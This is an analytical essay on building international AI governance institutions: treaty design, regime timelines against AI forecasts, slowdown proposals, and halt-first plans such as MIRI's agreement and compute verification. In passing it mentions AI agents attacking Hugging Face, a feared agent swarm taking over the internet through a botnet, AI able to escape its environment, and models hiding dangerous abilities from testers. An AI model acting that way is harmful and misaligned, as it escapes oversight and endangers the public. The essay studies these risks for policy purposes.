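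Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South (mainly poorer countries). Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support suggests he doesn't see it as a threat to the UN's work. But the United States is not a founder, and would be unlikely to accept an AI inspectorate based in Shanghai and led by its main rival.

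Because WAICO has a founding treaty and a permanent headquarters, it may be harder to change or merge than the safety-institute network. It could also draw officials from poorer countries away from the UN dialogue, especially if China offers them training or computing power. But China could also use it to negotiate with the network's members. Rival institutions don't always stay apart. Britain, for example, left a competing trade association to join the European Community.

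There is little sign so far that weak AI bodies have reduced demand for stronger ones. Since the UN panel first met, Finland and Norway have called for an institution that could help verify compliance, and Singapore has proposed a framework convention. Most of the resistance comes from governments that don't want strong international rules, above all the United States, which also voted against the panel. Weak bodies could still crowd out stronger ones later, if they become familiar and governments cite them as a reason to do nothing more.

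### Rules that make change easier

A review clause is the usual remedy for lock-in, but it often achieves little because the old arrangement continues if the review fails. This happened at the Forum on Forests in 2005. At the conventional weapons conference in 2026, procedural disputes prevented any review of how well members were applying the convention. A review puts more pressure on opponents of change if they lose something when it ends without agreement.

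A **sunset date** ends an institution unless its members renew it, which creates pressure to strengthen it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, so countries without nuclear weapons could bargain for a test ban in 1995. But the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so those countries can't use that pressure again. A sunset date can also end a strong agreement. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Sunset dates therefore suit forums and panels better than inspectorates.

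**Amendment by majority** worked well in the Montreal Protocol. Members can tighten limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. In 1992 they used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of CFCs in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. Members have generally reached consensus on such changes, but a government that knows it can lose a vote has more reason to compromise. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. An AI treaty could likewise let members vote to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but require a new agreement to regulate something else.

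Shipping shows how much it matters whether a government's silence counts as rejecting or accepting a change. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only if two-thirds of members accepted it, and none of those that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever did. The 1974 version let most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping, objected. Governments have updated it regularly since.

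**Powers that activate at a threshold** let governments agree on a strong power before they are ready to use it. When governments founded the International Criminal Court in 1998, they couldn't agree on how it should prosecute the crime of aggression. In 2010 they settled on a definition and decided that the power would begin after thirty ratifications and a further vote. It took effect in July 2018. But the court can't use it against the leaders of countries that haven't joined, so it can't prosecute Russian leaders for aggression against Ukraine. A similar provision in the UN Charter failed more clearly. It lets the Security Council call on armed forces that members promise in special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one.

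Negotiators can also refuse to open a weak agreement for signature until they have settled the hardest part. Governments did this with the pandemic agreement by delaying signature until they agree on the annex on sharing dangerous viruses. In May 2026 they decided they needed more time, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that they were still negotiating in September. Waiting avoids locking in a weak treaty but leaves no treaty in force in the meantime.

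An AI agency could combine the shipping rule with a power that takes effect later. Suppose thirty countries set up an agency that begins by collecting incident reports, and its charter says that data-centre inspections will start in 2030. If the charter required a two-thirds vote to start them, eleven opponents could block them. Requiring that vote to postpone them instead would let eleven supporters make sure they go ahead on time. Governments that dislike inspections would notice this when negotiating the charter, and some might refuse to join. Others might accept inspections in four years more readily than inspections next year, particularly if they had a say in how the agency tested its methods before then.

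## Whether there is time to build in stages

A charter that starts data-centre inspections in 2030 does nothing about a system that a company builds in 2028. Critics of staged plans fear that AI will outpace any sequence of institutions, and their objection comes down to an inequality. If the stages of a plan take t₁, t₂, … tₙ years, and the systems it has to govern will arrive in T years, the plan protects anyone only if

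t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ < T

The time needed to build in stages should be counted up to the first stage with enough power to deal with the danger, including the time that power needs to take effect. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement, for example, took months to draft but years to bring into force for EURATOM and Japan.

The right-hand side depends on the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On his estimate, T could run out between March and September 2027. A plan aimed at the dangers of superintelligence probably has longer.

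An institution built too late to govern the first AI systems can still govern later ones if the first do limited damage. It must be ready before the first systems only where they could cause irreversible harm.

### How long regimes have taken

The numbers in brackets in the table are years since an early proposal, or since the event or scientific work that prompted governments to act.

| Regime | Count begins | Working body or treaty | Strong powers |
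|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | 1950, French proposal | 1952 (2) | 1952 (2), binding decisions and fines |
| International Monetary Fund | 1942, US Treasury outline | 1947 (5) | 1947 (5), control over exchange rates |
| INF Treaty | 1981, formal talks | 1988 (7) | 1988 (7), missile-site inspections |
| Money laundering (FATF) | 1989, G7 decision | 1989 (0) | 2000 (11), public blacklist |
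| Banking (Basel Committee) | 1974, Herstatt's failure | 1975 (1) | 1988 (14), capital standard that members put into law |
| Ozone | 1974, scientific warning | 1988 (14) | 1989 (15), binding cuts |
| Chemical weapons | 1980, Geneva working group | 1997 (17) | 1997 (17), challenge inspections |
| Climate | 1988, founding of the IPCC | 1994 (6) | 2005 (17), binding limits for some countries |
| Trade | 1945, American proposals | 1948 (3) | 1995 (50), binding rulings |
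| Nuclear safeguards | 1946, UN commission | 1957 (11) | 1997 (51), Additional Protocol |
| Civil aviation | 1944, Chicago conference | 1947 (3) | 1999 (55), compulsory audits |
| Complete nuclear test ban | 1954, Indian proposal | 1996 (42) | On-site inspections still not in force |

The median time to strong powers is about 16 years. Counting from the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, that would be 2039. If AI followed the nuclear timetable, an AI agency would open in 2034 and get something like the Additional Protocol in 2074.

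These dates are rough because the starting points are debatable. Counting chemical weapons from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would give 72 years instead of 17. The table also leaves out most of the regimes that failed, so it makes institution-building look faster than it is.

The three fastest regimes all began with full powers, and a few governments settled their main terms. The regimes that gained strong powers later took between 11 and 55 years to do so. This suggests that a plan with a short deadline needs a small group of founders who agree on a lot. It doesn't show that the slower regimes could have skipped their early stages, since the fast ones may have moved quickly because their founders already agreed.

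*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that building the institutions "may take years or decades". Belfield compares this with the nuclear regime and takes comfort that progress is incremental and has already begun. AI governance is ahead of the nuclear timetable. The UN Atomic Energy Commission gave up three years after it was set up, without having created anything. Three years after the Bletchley Park summit, there is already a UN panel on AI and a network of safety institutes.

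He also suggests that AI governance might be easier because regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a decades-long path looks risky if, as he thinks, a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power by 2030 as GPT-4's did.

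### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts range from about 2027 to well after 2050, partly because they are about different things.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

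A later update from the AI Futures Project, in the summer of 2026, includes a simple calculation of when an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If AI now makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in one study the group cites, the date is about a year later.

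His colleague Brendan Halstead is less confident, and gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The group now assumes in all its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts for a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, say 2047. After including the chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures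 imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, is in between. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, its users in February 2026 gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the Metaculus definition includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet, but omits the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

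Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, has a median date of 2039 for superintelligence, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe comes first. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI to reach a lower bar, outperforming good professionals, later than that.

### From 2028 to 2050

| If the systems arrive in | An agency in 2034 is | Strong powers in 2039 are | An Additional Protocol in 2074 is |
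|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 years late | 11 years late | 46 years late |
| 2033 | 1 year late | 6 years late | 41 years late |
| 2039 | 5 years early | Just on time | 35 years late |
| 2050 | 16 years early | 11 years early | 24 years late |

If the dangerous systems arrive in 2028, no plan in the table would be ready. An institution proposed in January 2027 and built as fast as the European Coal and Steel Community would not open until 2029. If the systems arrive in 2050, governments could spend until 2033 on a failed first attempt, start again at the median pace and still finish in time. The full nuclear timetable is too slow for any of these dates, so a planner who wants to copy the IAEA has to explain why AI inspectors would get wide access in much less than 51 years.

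The forecasts also give very different odds. By Halstead's figures, an agency that opened at the end of 2034 would have about a one in five chance of arriving before an Automated Coder. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, it would have a better than four in five chance of arriving before AI outperformed good professionals. Some of that difference is because the forecasts use different milestones. An Automated Coder might not be dangerous in itself, but it could greatly speed up work on systems that are.

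The 2034 column is also optimistic. The IAEA had nothing to inspect when it opened, so an agency that governments set up on the same timetable might not provide any protection at first.

### Running the stages in parallel

Governments can start one stage before finishing the last. Xinhua reports that Guterres wants them to work towards a framework with independent oversight while the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue do their work. Amodei says the three steps of his plan, which run from outside evaluators in each company to global coordination, need not be taken strictly in order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route" because laws take time.

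When stages overlap, the inequality should use the length of the longest chain of dependent steps instead of the sum of all the stages. Suppose that a scientific assessment needs two years, common standards three, inspection trials three, treaty talks four and ratification two. If the stages run one after another from January 2027, they take 14 years and finish at the end of 2040. If the first four all start in January 2027, the longest chain is four years of talks followed by two of ratification, and the treaty takes effect at the end of 2032.

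That saves eight years, but only because the example assumes quick talks. The negotiations on chemical weapons took 12 years, and with talks that long, the parallel plan would also need 14 years. Overlapping stages can save a lot of technical and administrative time, but they can't make the United States and China agree sooner.

Holding several negotiations at once would also have drawbacks. Negotiators would have to write inspection rules before trials had shown which tools work, though they could put the technical details in an annex that members can update by vote. Poorer countries might struggle to staff all the talks.

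Some stages can start quickly. Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and by the end of November the company had begun working with them. This required only one company's consent, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a government would admit foreign inspectors. But the evaluators could learn what an inspector needs to see while diplomats are still debating whether to allow inspections.

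### Drafting early, and the 1963 test-ban talks

Governments can also shorten the last stage by drafting the treaty before they are ready to sign it. The usual example of a quickly negotiated treaty is the 1963 ban on all but underground nuclear tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators opened their final talks in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The treaty took effect on 10 October.

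Those ten days came after almost five years of work. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries studied how to detect tests, and formal talks began that October. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft of the partial ban, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Cuban missile crisis that autumn made both superpowers keener on an agreement. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and the negotiators in Moscow could build on the 1962 draft.

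The draft saved time, but dropping the part that needed inspectors saved more. Each side could already detect most tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. The narrower agreement still let both superpowers test underground, which they did for decades, and France and China did not join it.

If AI talks began in January 2027 and took as long as the test-ban talks, a treaty would be in force at the start of 2032. To move that quickly, negotiators would probably have to choose a limit that governments can check from outside, such as a cap on the size of data centres. Such a limit would help if the danger comes mainly from ever larger training runs, but it would do much less about a company that used its existing data centres to run AI agents that improve the next model.

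During the same talks, the three nuclear powers also paused testing informally, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause began in November 1958 and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. So rivals can hold back for nearly three years on little more than each other's word, although this pause ended without an agreement. It was also easy to see whether the pause was being kept, because a test in the atmosphere is harder to hide than a training run would be.

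### Slowing AI down

The remaining reply is to make T larger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

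That headline goes further than the letter. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also disagreed about what pacing should mean. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

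Amodei's September essay goes further. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes that "an extra year or two" spent making models safer before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

A delay of one or two years would make a difference to a staged plan in only two of the twelve cases in the table above. It would let an agency planned for 2034 open before systems that would otherwise have arrived in 2033, and it would put strong powers planned for 2039 in place shortly before systems otherwise due that year. It would fall far short of closing a gap of six years or more. But Amodei wants the time mainly for technical work, and if that work succeeded, the world would depend less on finishing the institutions.

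The measures Amodei has proposed so far would also provide less than a year of extra time. In November, he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He suggested that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

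In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of each measure.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

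He estimates that postponing the training run would slow progress by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the legal wait would have to be several times more effective than he estimates to provide even one extra year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar point about the voluntary wait. If AI needs six more generations of models to become extremely dangerous, a 14-day wait after each adds 84 days.

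A longer American slowdown could let China catch up. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. To prevent that, an American slowdown of a year or two would need Chinese cooperation or a larger lead. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and therefore that international coordination probably is too.

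This makes the reply partly circular, because governments would need one agreement to gain time to negotiate another. The first agreement could be much simpler, like the informal pause in nuclear testing, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei's support for keeping advanced chips from China makes that accusation somewhat more credible.

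### Whether uncertainty favours a small start

Forecasts about AI often change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A government could reasonably decide not to rely heavily on any of them. A panel or a testing network is cheap, is useful whatever happens, and can grow if the danger becomes clearer. An inspectorate designed in a hurry might monitor the wrong thing. Belfield admits that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres less important.

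AI might arrive early, when a small start would be too little. Whether to try for strong powers at once depends largely on how much a failed attempt would damage the slower plan. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that dangerous systems arrive before the slow plan can finish, and that the plan works whenever it has time. Its chance of protecting the world is then 70 percent. Suppose a quick attempt at a strong treaty has a 20 percent chance of success, and governments can fall back on the slow plan if it fails. If failure does no damage, trying the quick route first raises the chance of protection to 76 percent. If one failure in five spoils relations so badly that the slow plan fails too, the chance falls to about 65 percent. In this example, the quick attempt is worth making as long as it ruins the slow plan in fewer than about one failure in nine.

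The historical evidence is mixed on how much damage a failed negotiation does. Governments still founded the IAEA after the Baruch Plan failed, and GATT survived the failure of the International Trade Organization, but the collapse of the talks on inspecting biological weapons set back efforts to agree on inspections by twenty years. With AI, governments could limit the damage by keeping treaty talks separate from the UN panel and the network of safety institutes, so that scientists and testers could keep working if a country walked out of the talks.

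## Plans that halt superintelligence first and build institutions afterwards

Most staged plans postpone limits on AI development until inspectors exist to check them. If dangerous systems arrive in 2028, those limits will come too late. Some campaigners and researchers would therefore impose the limits first. They think superintelligence could kill everyone, so governments that wait for institutions may not be able to correct the mistake. Their plans differ on who should stop first and how to verify that the others have stopped.

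### National bans before a treaty

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by the British campaign group ControlAI, sets out a plan in three phases. In Phase 0, called Safety, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they build international institutions so that these measures withstand rogue developers and rivalry between governments. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and build AI that is safe by design.

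Phase 0 would forbid AI that improves other AI, can break out of its environment, or has abilities that nobody can bound in advance. It would also limit how capable general systems may be. National regulators would license developers and could shut down projects, revoke licences and prosecute.

Halting first lets a government begin with its own laws, but the government has to stop its companies before it knows what its rivals will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The plan also needs regulators who can resist political pressure. Such regulators are hard to imagine in China and hard to guarantee in any country that treats AI as a matter of national security.

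The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a more cautious start in *Keep the Future Human*. The US government would ask companies to stop training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. A rival that feared a long American lead would have a reason to agree, but one that expected to catch up in six months might keep training until the Americans gave up.

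### A treaty for every country

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, also urges individual countries to stop now, but accepts that they won't stop for long on their own. It wants all UN members to sign a treaty against training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took twice the treaty's limit on operations, so the treaty would also forbid training GPT-4 again.

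Under PauseAI's proposed treaty, an agency like the IAEA would approve large training runs and new model releases. PauseAI names no penalty for a country that breaks the treaty. If every UN member must sign before the ban begins, a single government could delay it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is the clearest example of a plan to ban first and build institutions later. Members would ban training above a compute threshold, then negotiate over an agency to enforce it. In the meantime they would have no inspectors, but they would have whistleblower protections, new communication channels and emergency plans.

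### A ban with its own inspectors

MIRI has written the most detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and the ban and the body that checks it would begin together. The main limits are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or retrain an existing one with more than 10²³.
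- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under monitoring.
- Nobody may do research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In urgent cases its director could change them for thirty days without waiting for the Council.

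The penalties would begin with sanctions and the loss of AI hardware. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

MIRI is one of the groups keenest to halt superintelligence development immediately, but it also sketches a conventional six-stage route for a world that isn't ready to do so. The United States and China would begin by making declarations and tracking hardware, then notify each other of large training runs, then test verification and negotiate the limits. The ban would take effect in the fourth stage. The fifth would be for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth for building it. MIRI calls this a hypothetical scenario,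 not a recommendation.

### A pause that waits for a finding

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, thinks that few governments would accept an immediate pause, because AGI may still be a long way off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime (*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*). Under the group's proposed treaty, set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, developers above a compute threshold could continue if they passed audits of their models, security and management. The group's *New AI safety treaty paper out* says that development would stop when AI safety institutes found that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable.

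This trigger is much clearer than those in most staged plans, but it depends on institutes that have access to the models and can order a halt. Even the British institute briefly lost access in September, and China is outside the network. Governments would have to strengthen the institutes before the treaty could work, so of the plans in this section, this one departs least from the usual order of building institutions first.

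MIRI rejects waiting for a finding because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. It also argues that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, since afterwards they would have to control the use of that model as well as the training of the next one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects only preparing to halt later, because the situation may not get much clearer in time.

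The choice between a ban and the conditional treaty depends on how AI becomes dangerous. If its abilities grow steadily and tests detect them, the treaty would provide much of the safety of a ban with far fewer drawbacks. If a model can gain a dangerous ability between two tests, or hide one from the testers, the institutes might order the pause too late.

| | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's agreement | Conditional treaty | PauseAI |
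|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | AI that improves AI, can escape, or is too generally capable | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Development that safety institutes find too risky | Training of general AI above GPT-4's level, including runs above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who starts | Individual countries | The United States and China | Treaty members | All UN members, though any country can begin alone |
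| Who verifies | National regulators, then an international system | A technical body, with American and Chinese intelligence agencies | A network of safety institutes | An agency like the IAEA |
| Penalty | Closure, loss of licence, prosecution | Sanctions, loss of chips, and force as a last resort | An order to pause | None stated |
| Length | 20 years | No fixed term, possibly decades | As long as the risks stay unacceptable | No fixed term, possibly for ever |
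| Condition for ending | A stable international system and a science of safe AI | A record of solving safety problems, expert consensus, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project | Risks become acceptable | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |

Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC proposal also begins with a ban, but exempts a single joint project.

### Checking compliance from the first day

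A government that stops its own companies will immediately want to know whether its rivals have stopped theirs. The usual sequence leaves this verification until last, and the Future of Life Institute found no existing international initiative on compliance or emergency response for AI.

*A Narrow Path* avoids the problem domestically by using national regulators, but this gives countries no way to check one another during Phase 0. PauseAI lists methods such as tracking chips and monitoring electricity use, but doesn't say which must work before the treaty takes effect.

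MIRI proposes finding the largest clusters first. The table shows how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the banned level of training, and when MIRI expects authorities to have registered clusters of that size.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
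| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The smaller clusters are hard to find, but they are also slow, so inspectors can leave them until later. This is a good reply to the objection that verification must be complete before a halt can start, but it is inconsistent with the agreement's main text, which gives members only 120 days to register every cluster down to the smallest. The largest clusters could finish a banned run within hours, so MIRI expects governments to begin tracking chips before the agreement takes effect. Some of the work that staged plans put first would therefore have to come first in this plan too.

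MIRI's other answer is to make owners turn off any data-centre chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and to make factories stop producing AI chips if nobody can monitor them. MIRI thinks secure ways to monitor chips remotely would take two to five years to develop, and it would keep inspectors on site until then. Requiring these shutdowns would let governments begin a halt while verification tools are still immature, but they might have to shut down useful AI services while the inspectors learned their job.

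A hidden data centre is harder to deal with. Members could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI says it modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule would fit MIRI's aims better, although it would also require a larger council.

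As the agreement stands, each superpower would rely on its own spies and the threat of sanctions or attack to deter the other. Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, compares the members to a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies that united against an urgent threat. The comparison applies only if both governments see superintelligence as a greater danger than each other. Otherwise, a mistaken report about a secret data centre could lead to the war that the coalition was supposed to prevent.

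### When a halt would end

None of these plans gives a measurable condition for resuming development. MIRI wants a safety field with a years-long record of solving problems and a consensus that its methods work, but it doesn't say how many years or whose consensus. PauseAI asks for a guarantee of safety, which is stricter. *A Narrow Path* comes closest to addressing the gap, because one aim of its last phase is to measure intelligence.

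A test score for deciding when to reopen development would be hard to choose. To be 95 percent confident that a model would fail dangerously in fewer than one trial in 10,000, governments would need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. Because the ban forbids building superintelligence, the trials would have to use weaker models, and a method that works on those might fail on superintelligence. MIRI therefore reasonably asks for a scientific judgment instead. But a judgment leaves governments more room to reopen development because they want the profits, or to keep it closed because they benefit from the ban.

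The procedure for ending a halt matters as much as the standard for ending it. The United States and China, the two members of MIRI's original Executive Council, could each veto higher limits, so either could keep the halt in force after the other's scientists thought it safe to resume. A text that AI for Less Suffering attributes to PauseAI would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of even a safe superhuman system. That would give smaller countries some say over when a halt ends, unlike MIRI's agreement.

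In an online discussion of MIRI's *New report*, one commenter said the lack of an exit plan was not a decisive objection. They also weren't swayed by the worry that progress would be dangerously fast after a thirty-year pause, because governments able to stop AI could also choose to restart it slowly. This is plausible if the governments still agree in thirty years. If the agreement collapses, there may be no time to write an exit plan, which is a good reason to write one at the start. The plan could, for example, raise the training limit in small steps and require several years without a serious failure between them.

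### Evasion, power and lost benefits

A fixed limit on training gets weaker as methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in under three years a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-4 without crossing MIRI's 10²⁴ limit, and in about seven years could do so without needing approval at all. If the ban on research slowed this progress to a quarter of its usual speed, these points would arrive after about 11 and 28 years. A halt lasting decades therefore depends on a very effective research ban.

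MIRI thinks monitoring researchers can work because few people have the necessary skills. It puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. This might reveal a large secret project, but MIRI admits that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers would be harder to detect.

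Existing models pose a more immediate problem. In August 2025 MIRI did not think that running them would do much to advance superintelligence, so its agreement concentrates on training. Since then AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo estimates that AI has doubled the speed of programmers at AI companies. A training ban that began now would leave such models in use. MIRI warned that monitoring everything they do would require much more intrusive checks.

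Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. In MIRI's agreement, the Executive Council could amend the text without a vote of the other members, which may only make recommendations. MIRI replies that, without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company might control superintelligence, and that safeguards could limit abuse by governments. This is a fair argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't give other countries a reason to accept amendments they had no vote on. Requiring approval from, say, half of them would still let the two superpowers act quickly in an emergency.

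The benefits lost to a halt depend on what AI people could still use. MIRI would allow existing models, specialised systems for purposes such as medicine, and some exceptions to the training limit. It acknowledges that the world would forgo other useful abilities and that the United States would give up its lead, but considers this worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is only 10 percent. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000, or who expects general AI to cure major diseases within a decade, could reasonably disagree, and none of these plans resolves that disagreement.

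### Support for a halt in late 2026

Public calls for a ban on superintelligence have grown. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement supporting a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. By May 2026 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) referred to "widespread calls" for an international prohibition. Yet when MIRI's agreement appeared in conference proceedings that July, the abstract still acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

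People inside the industry have moved less far towards supporting a halt. In their July letter, AI company employees asked only for the ability to slow down, and Amodei has rejected a pause. Governments have taken a similar position. The Call for Control suggests that states meet when AI crosses dangerous thresholds, but it does not ask them to stop training.

The conditional treaty is closest to what these governments already support, because it would also let development continue until testers found an unacceptable danger. The signatories would mainly have to accept that crossing a threshold leads to a pause instead of a meeting. The United States and China, which have not signed, would have to change their positions much more.
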